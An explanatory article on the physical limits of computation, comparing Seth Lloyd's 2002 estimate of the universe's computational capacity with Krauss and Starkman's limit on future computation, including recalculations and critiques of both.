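# How much the universe can compute: Lloyd's 2002 estimate and the Krauss–Starkman limit

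## The physical limits behind the two estimates

The laws of nature place limits on any computer, whatever its design. These limits come from quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, and for very large systems also from gravity and cosmology. Two well-known estimates apply them to the universe. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations on about 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that no civilization can process more than 1.35 × 10^120 bits from now on, however long it lasts. The two estimates rest on partly different physics.

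### Speed

An elementary operation changes the state of something, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. For the change to count, the new state must be fully distinguishable from the old one. In quantum mechanics that means the two states are orthogonal, so that some measurement can tell them apart with certainty. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E above its ground state (the lowest energy it can have) takes at least this long to reach an orthogonal state:

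t = πħ/2E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a sum of components of definite energy, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes orthogonal to its starting point when the components have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. If p_n is the weight of the component with energy E_n, the overlap between the state at time t and the state at the start is S(t) = Σ p_n exp(−iE_n t/ħ), and orthogonality means S = 0. Margolus and Levitin apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards, to the real part of S. This gives

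Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts both vanish, which gives the theorem, 2Et/πħ ≥ 1. Physicists already had a similar bound that used the spread of the energy instead of its average. But a system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread, and the older bound set no useful limit on such a system.

The theorem allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied this limit to an imagined "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which puts all of its energy into computing. By E = mc², that energy is 9.0 × 10^16 joules. Since πħ is 3.3 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, the limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

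Lloyd gives two reasons why real laptops fall far short of the limit. Nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for computation, and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. Even a machine that kept its matter in ordinary form and stored one bit per atomic nucleus would perform only about 10^40 operations per second. The rate 2E/πħ applies to a system that alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a system passing through a long sequence of new states runs at half that rate, about 3 × 10^33 steps per second for each joule, but a factor of two hardly matters in estimates as large as 10^120.

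A parallel computer cannot beat the limit. If a thousand gates share the energy equally, each runs a thousandth as fast as a single gate with all of it, so together they perform the same number of operations per second. Whether a few fast gates or many slow ones work better depends on the problem, but the total rate depends only on the energy. The bound can therefore apply even to things that look nothing like a computer, such as a cloud of gas.

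The theorem requires energy to be present while the state changes, but nothing in the proof requires that energy to become heat. Margolus and Levitin's example is a system in an equal combination of two energy states, with energies zero and 2E. It alternates between two orthogonal states at the maximum rate while its average energy stays at E. Lloyd describes the energy as a loan from a battery to the gate, returned when the operation is over. A system with a fixed amount of energy can therefore keep computing for as long as it is undisturbed, and the number of operations grows with time.

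### Memory

A collection of m two-state systems has 2^m possible states and can hold m bits. More generally, a system with W distinguishable states can hold log₂ W bits. Thermodynamics already has a measure of the number of states, the entropy S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Dividing by k removes the physical units, and dividing by ln 2 converts a natural logarithm into a logarithm to base 2, so the memory in bits is

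I = S/(k ln 2).

The entropy in this formula is the largest the system could have, given its energy and volume. It measures how many states are available. During a calculation, a computer is in one definite state and its actual entropy can be zero, but its maximum entropy is unchanged, just as a hard disk has the same capacity when its data is known.

Lloyd calculates the maximum memory of the ultimate laptop, which has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, by assuming that all its mass is converted into radiation within that volume. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and store about 2 × 10^31 bits. A kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each nucleus, would store about 10^25 bits. The larger figure is an upper limit and hardly a practical design, since the memory would resemble a nuclear explosion.

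This calculation leaves out gravity, which raises the limit. The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its horizon, measured in Planck squares (about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres on a side). Under the holographic bound, the surface area of any region, in the same units, limits the information inside it. Lloyd rounds the limit to one bit per Planck square. Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* gives the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's argument that ordinary matter cannot get near this limit. In Planck units, radiation at temperature T filling a region of width L has energy of roughly T⁴L³ and entropy of roughly T³L³. Heating it adds entropy, but once the energy exceeds about L, the region collapses into a black hole. The temperature therefore cannot rise above about L^(−1/2), which limits the entropy to about L^(3/2). Since the surface area A grows as L², the maximum entropy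 of the radiation is about A^(3/4), whereas that of a black hole of the same size is about A.

The surface of something the size of the observable universe is about 10^120 Planck squares, so matter and radiation can hold about 10^90 bits, while the limit with gravity included is about 10^120 bits. Lloyd gives both figures, but the second is correct only if the gravitational field can itself store information. A full account of how it would do so needs a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have. The second limit also applies to a given size, not a given mass. A kilogram crushed into a black hole would be so small that it could hold only 4 × 10^16 bits, far fewer than the same kilogram spread through a litre.

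### Erasure

Computing need not use up energy, but deleting information does. The physicist Rolf Landauer established this in 1961, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a derivation that needs only the second law of thermodynamics. Take a memory with two states, 0 and 1, each equally likely. Its entropy is k ln 2. Now reset it to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state remains possible, so its entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. If they are at temperature T, gaining that much entropy means absorbing heat of at least

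Q = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Bérut and his co-authors tested Landauer's limit by storing a bit in the position of a glass bead two micrometres across. The bead was suspended in water, and a laser held it in either of two neighbouring traps. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, dragged the bead to one side by moving the water, and raised the barrier again. They repeated the procedure hundreds of times and averaged the heat released. As they slowed the cycle, the average approached kT ln 2.

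The gap between present computers and the limit depends on what one counts. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) uses 6.5 × 10^-16 joules for one switching event in a fast logic gate of 2023, about 200,000 times the limit at room temperature. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives a factor of a billion for modern computers.

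The limit applies only where information is lost. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate loses none, since its output determines its input. Reversible computing uses only gates whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. One example is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, which are preserved so that the step can be undone.

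Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. The usual method is to run it forward while keeping every intermediate result, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run it in reverse, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Bennett answers critics who hold that every step of any real device must dissipate at least kT ln 2. He points to explicit models in which the energy dissipated per step shrinks towards zero as the machine runs more slowly. There is also some laboratory support. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge across a resistor without erasing known information, and the heat released could be much less than kT ln 2.

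In practice, a reversible machine still dissipates energy when it corrects errors, because it has to erase the wrong bits, and this takes the same minimum energy as any other erasure. Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in every 10^10 operations. Computing with no minimum energy per step is therefore an ideal that engineers can approach, and how much energy goes to erasure depends on how reliable the hardware is.

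### Horizons and the lowest temperature

To apply these limits to the universe, we have to decide how much of it to include. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the most distant matter whose light can have reached us is now 46.4 billion light years away (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*), because space stretched while the light travelled. This distance marks the particle horizon, which encloses everything that can have affected us since the Big Bang and is the relevant boundary for counting past computation.

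The event horizon is the greatest distance that light leaving today can ever reach. It exists because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years in today's distances. We can see a galaxy that is now 30 billion light years away by light it emitted long ago, but nothing we send today will ever reach it, and no one here will ever see what is happening in it today. Davis (2025) notes in *The Expanding Universe* that most of the galaxies in the famous deep images of the sky are already beyond the event horizon. The sphere inside the event horizon has less than 5% of the volume of the sphere inside the particle horizon, so a future civilization starting from Earth could reach and use far less of the universe than astronomers can observe.

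The acceleration comes from dark energy. If its density stays constant, it will dominate as matter thins out, and the universe will approach a de Sitter universe, in which distances grow exponentially at a fixed rate H. The event horizon is then at a fixed distance, c/H, where the expansion carries things away at the speed of light.

A horizon of this kind is faintly warm. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977, as *Adventures in de Sitter space* recounts, that an observer in a de Sitter universe detects thermal radiation from the horizon, much as a black hole's horizon gives off radiation. Its temperature is

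T = ħH/2πk,

which for our universe is about 2–3 × 10^-30 K. For comparison, the microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, is now at 2.73 K. That background cools as space expands and would eventually fall to any temperature one cared to name. At the doubling time for distances that Ord gives, 12 billion years, it would need about a hundred doublings, or 1.2 trillion years, to become as cold as the horizon. The horizon's own radiation does not fade in this way, because its temperature depends only on H, and H no longer changes. Nor can an observer escape it: *Modave Lecture Notes on de Sitter Space & Holography* (2023) points out that every observer in such a universe has a horizon and cannot get rid of it.

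A refrigerator could still cool its contents below the de Sitter temperature, but the radiation would keep warming them, so the refrigerator would have to run forever. Krauss and Starkman therefore treat the de Sitter temperature as the lowest at which a computer can usefully operate. All of this depends on dark energy staying constant. Davis mentions hints from recent surveys that it may vary, in which case H might never settle and the lowest temperature could be different or might not exist.

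### Steps and erasures

The Margolus–Levitin theorem and the Landauer limit both set a maximum on how much computation a given amount of energy allows. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits the number of reversible steps to 2Et/πħ, which is proportional to energy multiplied by time. The Landauer limit restricts the number of erasures to E/(kT ln 2), which is proportional to energy divided by temperature.

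Lloyd's 10^120 comes from multiplying energy by time, while Krauss and Starkman's 1.35 × 10^120 comes from dividing energy by temperature. A joule of energy held inside a computer allows up to 6 × 10^33 operations per second and is still there afterwards. A joule spent on erasure at room temperature erases about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, however long that takes, and becomes waste heat. It could erase more only in colder surroundings, and at the de Sitter temperature it would erase about 4 × 10^52 bits. Gurses makes the same distinction between Lloyd's bound, which counts the reversible steps of a given mass, and the number of irreversible operations that a given power supply can sustain.

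## Lloyd's count of the computation possible so far

Lloyd multiplies the energy of all the matter within the particle horizon by the age of the universe and divides by ħ to get 10^120 operations. He works only to the nearest few powers of ten, so he ignores a factor of 2π but would keep a factor as large as (2π)^6, about 60,000.

### Operations

Matter of density ρ has energy ρc² per cubic metre. In a universe of age t, light has travelled a distance of roughly ct, so the particle horizon encloses a volume of roughly c³t³ and energy of roughly ρc^5t³. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits the rate of operations to about this energy divided by ħ. Multiplying by the age gives the total:

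number of operations ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ.

The last step assumes that the rate has stayed the same since the Big Bang. This is nearly true, because a comoving region keeps its matter as it expands, and for most of cosmic history most of the energy has been in matter. Lloyd uses a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, or 3 × 10^17 seconds. The formula then gives about 2 × 10^119, which he rounds to 10^120.

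The density and the age are related, which allows a simpler formula. Our universe is close to the critical density, at which it has just enough energy to expand forever. Take a galaxy of mass m at distance R, moving away at speed HR, where H is the expansion rate. At the critical density its kinetic energy, mH²R²/2, equals the gravitational energy binding it to the matter inside that distance, 4πGmρR²/3. Solving for the density gives ρ = 3H²/8πG. Since H is roughly 1/t, the critical density is roughly 1/Gt², and substituting this into the count gives

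number of operations ≈ t²c^5/Għ = (t/t_P)².

Here t_P is the Planck time, √(Għ/c^5) or 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. The universe is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times old, and the square of that is 6.5 × 10^121. The count grows as the square of the age because the matter has had longer to compute and more of it has come within the horizon.

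### Bits

For the memory, Lloyd treats the universe like his ultimate laptop and imagines all the matter within the horizon converted into radiation that fills the same volume V. The energy density of radiation is proportional to T⁴, so the temperature would be given by kT ≈ (ħ³c^5ρ)^(1/4). The entropy per unit volume is 4ρc²/3T, and the total entropy comes to

S ≈ k(ρc/ħ)^(3/4) V.

With V equal to c³t³, the number of bits is (ρc^5t^4/ħ)^(3/4), which is the number of operations raised to the power 3/4. For 10^120 operations, this gives 10^90 bits.

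The entropy formula in the published paper has V^(1/4) where it should have V. As printed, it implies that doubling the volume of space filled with the same radiation would increase the entropy by only 19%. Lloyd's longer 2001 preprint has the same misprint, but the next line of both versions uses the correct power, so the result is unaffected.

If gravity can also store information, the holographic bound applies instead. The horizon's area is roughly c²t², and dividing it by the Planck length squared gives a maximum of (t/t_P)² bits, or about 10^120, the same as the maximum number of operations. Lloyd also considers operations performed by the gravitational field, with the same caveat about quantum gravity. Because the field's energy is negative and equal in size to the matter's energy, including these operations would at most double the count.

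### Current values and earlier eras

The distance to the particle horizon is 46.4 billion light years, more than three times ct, and the volume inside it is about 160 times c³t³. At today's density of matter, 2.7 × 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre including dark matter, that volume contains 9 × 10^70 joules. By the theorem, this energy can perform at most 5 × 10^104 operations per second, or about 2 × 10^122 over 13.8 billion years. Ordinary matter, about a sixth of the total, would account for 3.5 × 10^121 of these operations. Counting matter only from the moment it came within the horizon would roughly halve these figures.

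The radiation in Lloyd's memory calculation would have a temperature of about 24 K and could hold several times 10^92 bits. The three-quarters rule gives slightly less, so 10^92 is a reasonable round figure.

Lloyd notes in his paper that keeping all the numerical factors gives 10^123 operations. In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, the text of a 2002 talk, he puts the number at "10^122 or something like that". His famous figure of 10^120 is therefore probably too low by a factor of a hundred or more, even on his own assumptions.

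Sivanandam (2010), in *A Computational Anthropic Principle*, points out that Lloyd assumed a universe dominated by matter, with no dark energy. This assumption makes little difference to the count of past computation. The recalculation above already uses the measured age and horizon distance, which both reflect dark energy's effect on the expansion. Including the dark energy itself would multiply the count by less than three. If dark energy is the energy of empty space, there is also good reason to leave it out, because it belongs to the ground state and the theorem counts only energy above that.

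The early universe adds almost nothing to Lloyd's count. Before matter dominated, most of the energy was in radiation, which loses energy as space expands. The possible rate of operations therefore rises without limit as one goes back in time, but Lloyd shows that the total is at most twice what matter with the same final energy could have done in the same time. He dates the end of this era to about 700,000 years after the Big Bang, when (t/t_P)² was some 400 million times smaller than it is now. He estimates at most 10^20 operations, give or take a factor of 10^12, for inflation, the burst of exponential expansion that many cosmologists place at the very beginning.

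### A ceiling on past computation

Lloyd suggests that his numbers could be read as an upper limit on all the computation that can have happened since the Big Bang, a lower limit on the resources needed to simulate the universe, or the size of a computation that the universe itself performs. He expected only the last reading to be controversial.

The ceiling of 10^120 operations is far above what human-made computers have performed. In 2002 Lloyd made a deliberately high estimate of their total. He assumed a billion machines, each running at a billion cycles per second and performing 100,000 elementary operations per cycle, for 10^8 seconds. That makes 10^31 operations, and because computing power was growing so fast, he thought the total for all earlier years was no larger. The machines' combined memory was about 10^21 bits.

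*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts the combined speed of the world's electronic computers at about one zettaflop, or 10^21 operations per second. This is a hundredth of the rate Lloyd assumed for 2002, probably mainly because the units differ. A zettaflop counts arithmetic operations, each of which takes thousands of the elementary steps in Lloyd's count. At 10,000 steps each, a zettaflop would be 10^25 elementary operations per second. The figure also looks low for 2025. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so a million of them reach a zettaflop, and Nvidia has sold more than that. Neither adjustment would bring the total near the ceiling, since a zettaflop sustained since the Big Bang would come to only 4 × 10^38 operations.

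To show what 10^120 operations could do, Lloyd says they would be enough to factor a million-bit number with the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers. He gives no working, and the claim appears to be wrong. The standard estimate of the sieve's running time for a number N is

exp[1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

For a million-bit number this is about 10^418. 10^120 operations are enough for a number of about 40,000 bits, and 10^122 would add only about 2,000 bits. Lloyd's companion claim, that a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could factor a number of 10^60 bits, is reasonable, because with fast multiplication the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the number's length.

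Even the best possible machine would have trouble reaching the limit of 10^120 operations. Dividing them among 10^90 bits gives 10^30 operations per bit, or about a trillion per second, while a signal takes billions of years to cross the region. The machine would therefore be a vast number of separate computers, most of which could never exchange results. It would also have to make very few errors. Reilly and Lloyd argue that a black hole used as a computer would have too little room for the entropy that error correction produces. By the same reasoning, a universe with room for 10^90 bits of entropy could perform 10^120 operations only if fewer than about one in 10^30 went wrong.

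A deeper objection is to Lloyd's assumption that each logical step takes the computer to an orthogonal state. This assumption lets him apply the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits a system's speed by its energy. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer for which the assumption is false.

Jordan's machine has a memory and a clock, and the clock's position records how many steps of the program have run. The position behaves like a particle moving along a line, and each move to the next position applies one step to the memory. For a program of G steps, Jordan starts the clock as a quantum wave spread over about G positions and adds G idle steps before the program and G after it, so the whole wave starts before the program's first step and ends past its last.

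However long the program is, the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, with the wave before the program, on top of it and beyond it. A broad wave also has very little energy. As G increases, the energy falls as 1/G² but the number of steps per second falls only as 1/G, so the ratio of speed to energy has no upper limit. The time of any single step is very uncertain, but the order of the steps is fixed, so the machine still computes the right answer. The wave spreads out somewhat as it travels. In a worked example with more idle steps at each end, Jordan finds that the program finishes with a probability of at least 88%.

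Jordan does not conclude that computers can be infinitely fast. In his design, a longer program runs more slowly unless the forces between the machine's parts become stronger, so a maximum strength for those forces might restore a speed limit. A maximum density of quantum bits might also restore one, since signals between neighbours cannot travel faster than light. He also leaves open whether such a machine could withstand noise.

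The result still weakens Lloyd's upper limit. The quantity 2Et/πħ limits how many times matter can have changed to an orthogonal state, but it limits the number of logical steps only with a further assumption about how the computer works. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats Jordan's point that energy alone does not determine computing speed. Reilly and Lloyd restate the original limit in 2025 without citing Jordan.

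### A floor on the cost of simulation

Lloyd also argues that a computer simulating the universe directly would need at least 10^90 bits and 10^120 operations. He reasons that the computer must have at least as many parts as the universe, and take at least as many steps, to follow every particle through every change. A quantum computer can simulate any system with local interactions, using about as many quantum bits as the system has and a number of steps proportional to the time simulated.

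This is less secure than Lloyd suggests, because both of his figures are maximums and the universe may have done much less. The mass energy of a hydrogen atom would allow it 9 × 10^23 operations per second, but an isolated atom in its ground state doesn't change, so a simulator could store its state once and never update it. Most of the energy in Lloyd's count is also the mass energy of particles, which takes little part in what they do. The memory figure has a similar problem, because it assumes maximum entropy and the universe's entropy is far below the maximum.

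The figures could still describe the resources needed for a simulation that reserved memory for every possible state and performed a step for every operation the energy allows. A more efficient simulation might need far fewer. Lloyd leaves open how much extra computation the known particles and forces would require, and whether gravity can be simulated efficiently.

### The universe's own computation

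The most contentious reading is that the universe has actually performed these operations. Lloyd argues that every particle registers information, as a nuclear spin does by pointing up or down like a bit, and that almost any interaction between particles can serve as a quantum logic gate. The universe would then be computing its own evolution, and only a tiny part of it would be running anything like ordinary software. In the talk published by Edge, he says that famous scientists sent him hate mail about the paper and that the journal received angry letters.

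One objection is that physical change need not be computation. Lloyd concedes in the same talk that many people mean more by "computation" than information processing, and that one way to evolve in time is "just to sit there like a lump". A universal computer, in Alan Turing's sense, can run any program it is given. Existing computers show that the laws of physics allow such machines, but not that a cloud of gas is one. Sivanandam uses limits like Lloyd's to compare possible universes, but rejects the idea that the universe is a computer and applies the term to the reasoning of physicists.

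The total also depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Reilly and Lloyd count each making or breaking of a chemical bond in a living body as one. By that definition, a person using about 100 watts performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, as many as they estimate for all the world's electronic computers. Lloyd's definition for the universe is broader still. It counts energy E acting for a time πħ/2E as one operation, regardless of what happens. The idle hydrogen atom would perform 9 × 10^23 operations per second by this definition.

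In 2002 Lloyd left it to future research to decide whether this definition was sensible. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer* (2013), he argued that the universe can be regarded as a giant quantum computer, and that this view explains features of the universe that the ordinary laws of physics do not. The number 10^120 cannot settle whether the universe computes, because the calculation is the same either way.

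### The precision of physical laws

Paul Davies, in *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound*, uses Lloyd's estimate, which he gives as 10^122 bits, to question whether the laws of nature are exact. Physicists usually treat them as exact mathematical relationships, involving quantities with infinitely many digits that nothing in the universe could store or calculate in full. Davies starts from Landauer's view that a theory of physics should not rely on calculations that cannot be carried out. If Landauer was right, the laws can be only as precise as the universe's resources allow. Those resources grow with time, so Davies suggests in *The problem of what exists* that the laws began vague and became more precise as the universe aged.

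For most of physics this would make no detectable difference. Experiments have tested the conservation of electric charge, for example, to only about one part in 10^12. The limit matters for systems whose descriptions grow exponentially with their size. Describing a general entangled state of n two-state particles takes 2^n numbers, which exceeds 10^122 when n is a little over 400. Davies therefore predicted that a quantum computer with more than about 400 entangled components would not work as intended.

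Davies had already made a similar argument about biology in *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*. A chain of n amino acids has 20^n possible sequences and, on his rough estimate, 5^n possible shapes for each, which gives about 10^(2n) combinations. That number reaches 10^120 at 60 amino acids, about the length of the smallest working proteins. He took this as support for the idea that living things follow principles that no one could deduce from the physics of their atoms. But real proteins fold without trying every shape, and he accepts that a calculation could take shortcuts too.

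The prediction about quantum computers has the same weakness. A state with 10^122 components may still have a short description, just as a short program can generate endless digits of π. Davies accepts this for the starting state of Shor's algorithm, but suggests that random errors would make the state more complicated as the computation ran, until it passed the limit. Chips with more than 400 quantum bits now exist, and IBM announced one with 1,121 in 2023. They don't yet refute his prediction, because testing it requires keeping hundreds of quantum bits in a complicated entangled state with few errors.

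Davies also looks for evidence in inflation. When inflation began, the horizon's surface area was only about 10^19 Planck squares, and he infers that space could not have expanded by more than that factor. The original theory of inflation requires a factor of at least 10^20, which he calls marginally consistent with his limit, given how rough the calculation is. In his preprint, Lloyd uses a factor of about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, which fits less well.

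The argument depends on Landauer's premise. Davies acknowledges that if information is only a description of what we know, the limit need not constrain nature at all. Lloyd's figure shows only that nobody could calculate with infinite precision, not that the laws of physics are imprecise.

Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, uses Lloyd's figure to draw a boundary between physics and metaphysics. He proposes that whatever cannot be computed within the age of the universe belongs to metaphysics. If he means the present age, the boundary will move, because the number of possible operations has roughly quadrupled each time the age of the universe has doubled.

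## Krauss and Starkman's limit on future computation

Lloyd's count grows with the age of the universe, so it might seem that a civilization that never died out could compute without limit. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* that this was possible even with a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a living thing could be copied into a colder form that has the same thoughts more slowly. At temperature T, it would think at a speed proportional to T and use energy proportional to T for each thought, so its power consumption would be proportional to T².

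Waste heat is a problem for this plan. As the temperature T drops, the most heat that cold matter can radiate falls as T³, which is faster than the creature's heat production falls. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate. Suppose the temperature falls with time as t^(−p), and the creature is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T. Its total thought is then proportional to ∫t^(−2p) dt, and the energy it uses is proportional to ∫t^(−3p) dt. If p is more than 1/3 and no more than 1/2, the total thought is infinite and the energy used is finite.

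Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman replied in 2000, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, that constant dark energy rules out his plan. The de Sitter temperature sets a minimum on the energy each thought uses, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. They argued that hibernation would fail in any expanding universe, because the sleepers need an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson's plan fails if the acceleration continues, but he defended its core by replacing digital computers with analog ones.

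In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* (2001), Ćirković and Radujkov estimated how much computing a given supply of energy allows by dividing the energy by kT ln 2, the Landauer limit. The matter of one solar system, converted entirely into energy and used at today's background temperature of 2.73 K, would be enough to process 7 × 10^69 bits. At the de Sitter temperature, it would be enough for about 10^100. They left the far future for later work. In 2004, Krauss and Starkman did the calculation for all the matter a civilization could ever collect.

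### Collecting the energy

Krauss and Starkman assume that the universe is already de Sitter, which puts the horizon at c/H, about 14 billion light years away. In their scenario, a civilization sends self-replicating machines in every direction at almost the speed of light. Wherever the machines find matter, they convert it into radiation and beam it home. Krauss and Starkman suggest that the machines could do this by making tiny black holes, which evaporate almost at once. Sending the matter itself would be less efficient, because the expansion of the universe reduces the kinetic energy of a slow-moving object faster than it reduces the energy of light.

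How far the machines can usefully go is easiest to calculate in conformal time, which is measured on a clock that slows as space expands, so that light crosses the same comoving distance in each tick. In a de Sitter universe, the infinite future lasts only 1/H on this clock. Let x be the present distance of some matter as a fraction of c/H. A machine takes a fraction x of the remaining conformal time to reach the matter, and the radiation takes another x to come back. The round trip is possible only if 2x is less than 1, so only matter within half the horizon distance, or an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, can contribute.

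Redshift takes a share of the rest. When a fraction y of the conformal time has passed, distances have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − y). Radiation leaves the machine when that factor is 1/(1 − x) and arrives when it is 1/(1 − 2x). Its energy falls by as much as its wavelength stretches, so the fraction that survives is

(1 − 2x)/(1 − x).

Two thirds of the energy arrives from matter at a quarter of the horizon distance, a third from x = 0.4, and none from x = 0.5. Adding up the contributions from all distances, Krauss and Starkman find a total of

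E = Ω_m c^5/(128GH),

where Ω_m is matter's share of the universe's energy density, about 0.3. This is 1/64 of the energy of all the matter inside the horizon, or 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

At the de Sitter temperature, ħH/2πk or about 2.8 × 10^-30 K, erasing one bit costs 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Dividing the energy by this cost gives the limit:

number of bits ≤ πΩ_m c^5/(64ħGH² ln 2) = 1.35 × 10^120.

### Checking the total

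The integral behind the figure of 1/64 appears to contain a mistake. Krauss and Starkman multiply the volume of each shell of space by the density of matter in it and by the fraction of energy that survives the trip. They use the shell's volume today but its density when the machines arrive, which expansion has reduced to (1 − x)³ times today's value. Expansion also increases the shell's volume by the same factor that it lowers the density, so the shell still contains the same amount of matter. Their calculation therefore undercounts that matter by a factor of (1 − x)³.

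The published sum is equivalent to

∫ x²(1 − x)³ (1 − 2x)/(1 − x) dx, from x = 0 to 1/2,

which is 1/192, or 0.0052. Without the extra (1 − x)³ the integral is 17/24 − ln 2, or 0.0152. That makes the energy 2.9 times larger, about 1/22 of the matter's energy inside the horizon, and raises the limit to about 4 × 10^120 bits.

Assuming a pure de Sitter universe also lowers the result. Matter still makes up 30% of the energy density, so H is still falling and will level off at about 84% of today's value. Krauss and Starkman estimate that allowing for this would roughly double the energy in their calculation, but they leave the correction out of the 1.35 × 10^120. With the measured make-up of the universe and the lower final temperature, the corrected integral gives about 7 × 10^120 bits. This is five times the published limit, which is a small change for an estimate of this kind, but the calculation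 isn't precise enough to justify the three digits of "1.35".

### Computing on the spot

A civilization could avoid the redshift by leaving the matter where it is, computing there and sending home only the answers. The drawback is a deadline. A machine at distance x has to transmit its results while they can still reach home, which gives it a working time of

(1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x].

Each machine's working time is about 15 billion years at a quarter of the horizon distance and zero at half that distance. Krauss and Starkman multiply each machine's working time by the Margolus–Levitin rate, 2E/πħ operations per second, and add up the results. They conclude that this method processes about a sixth as many bits as the central computer. Their own formulas give a ratio of 1 to 8.6, and yield a sixth only if the ln 2 in the Landauer limit is left out. Removing the double dilution from both totals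 changes the ratio to about 1 to 9.5.

This comparison mixes two units. It counts every reversible step that the scattered machines' energy allows, but only erasures for the central computer. Counting the central computer's reversible steps too would remove its limit, because it has unlimited time.

Both methods also require bringing everything back to one place. If nothing had to be sent back, the machines could settle the region out to the full horizon distance and use all its matter locally, without losing energy to redshift. At the de Sitter temperature, that matter could supply enough energy for about 9 × 10^121 erasures, some 65 times the published limit. The settlements would eventually lose contact with one another, so no single observer could gather all the results. Krauss and Starkman's limit applies to what one observer can process, so a civilization that split into isolated settlements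 could do more computation in total.

### The end of Moore's law

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilization. They don't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct, since 10^120 is about 2^399 and 399 doublings at 18 months each take about 598 years.

This version starts from a single bit. If it started from the 10^31 operations that Lloyd estimated for all computers up to 2002, only 296 doublings would remain, which would take about 440 years at 18 months each or 590 years at two years each. In his October 2002 talk for Edge, Lloyd had given the same figure of 600 years as the time until computers would need all the matter and energy in the universe.

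The 600-year figure is a very loose upper limit. Reaching it would require harvesting matter from up to seven billion light years away, but even light travels only 600 light years in that time. Exponential growth would run out of nearby matter much sooner. Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology* noted that people in the semiconductor industry expected Moore's law to fail within a decade or two.

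### Why the number is close to Lloyd's

Krauss and Starkman call it interesting that their limit is comparable to Lloyd's 10^120, but they offer no explanation. The formulas supply most of one. In both calculations the available energy is roughly c^5/G multiplied by a cosmic time, which is the age t for Lloyd and 1/H for Krauss and Starkman. Lloyd then multiplies by t/ħ. Krauss and Starkman divide by kT, and since kT is ħH/2π, this is the same as multiplying by 2π/H and dividing by ħ. Apart from numerical factors, the results are

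(t/t_P)² for Lloyd and (1/Ht_P)² for Krauss and Starkman,

where t_P is the Planck time. The universe is 13.8 billion years old and 1/H is 14.0 billion years, so the two squares are 6.5 × 10^121 and 6.7 × 10^121.

The two times are close because we live soon after dark energy overtook matter. When the universe was a tenth of its present age, Lloyd's count would have been about a hundred times smaller. The limit on future computation would have been at least as high as it is now, because the final value of H is the same and more matter was within reach.

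The rest of the agreement comes from rounding. Krauss and Starkman keep their numerical factors, which divide 6.7 × 10^121 by about 50. Lloyd drops his and rounds his inputs. With the factors restored, his count is about 2 × 10^122, roughly 150 times the published limit on future computation and 30 times the corrected one.

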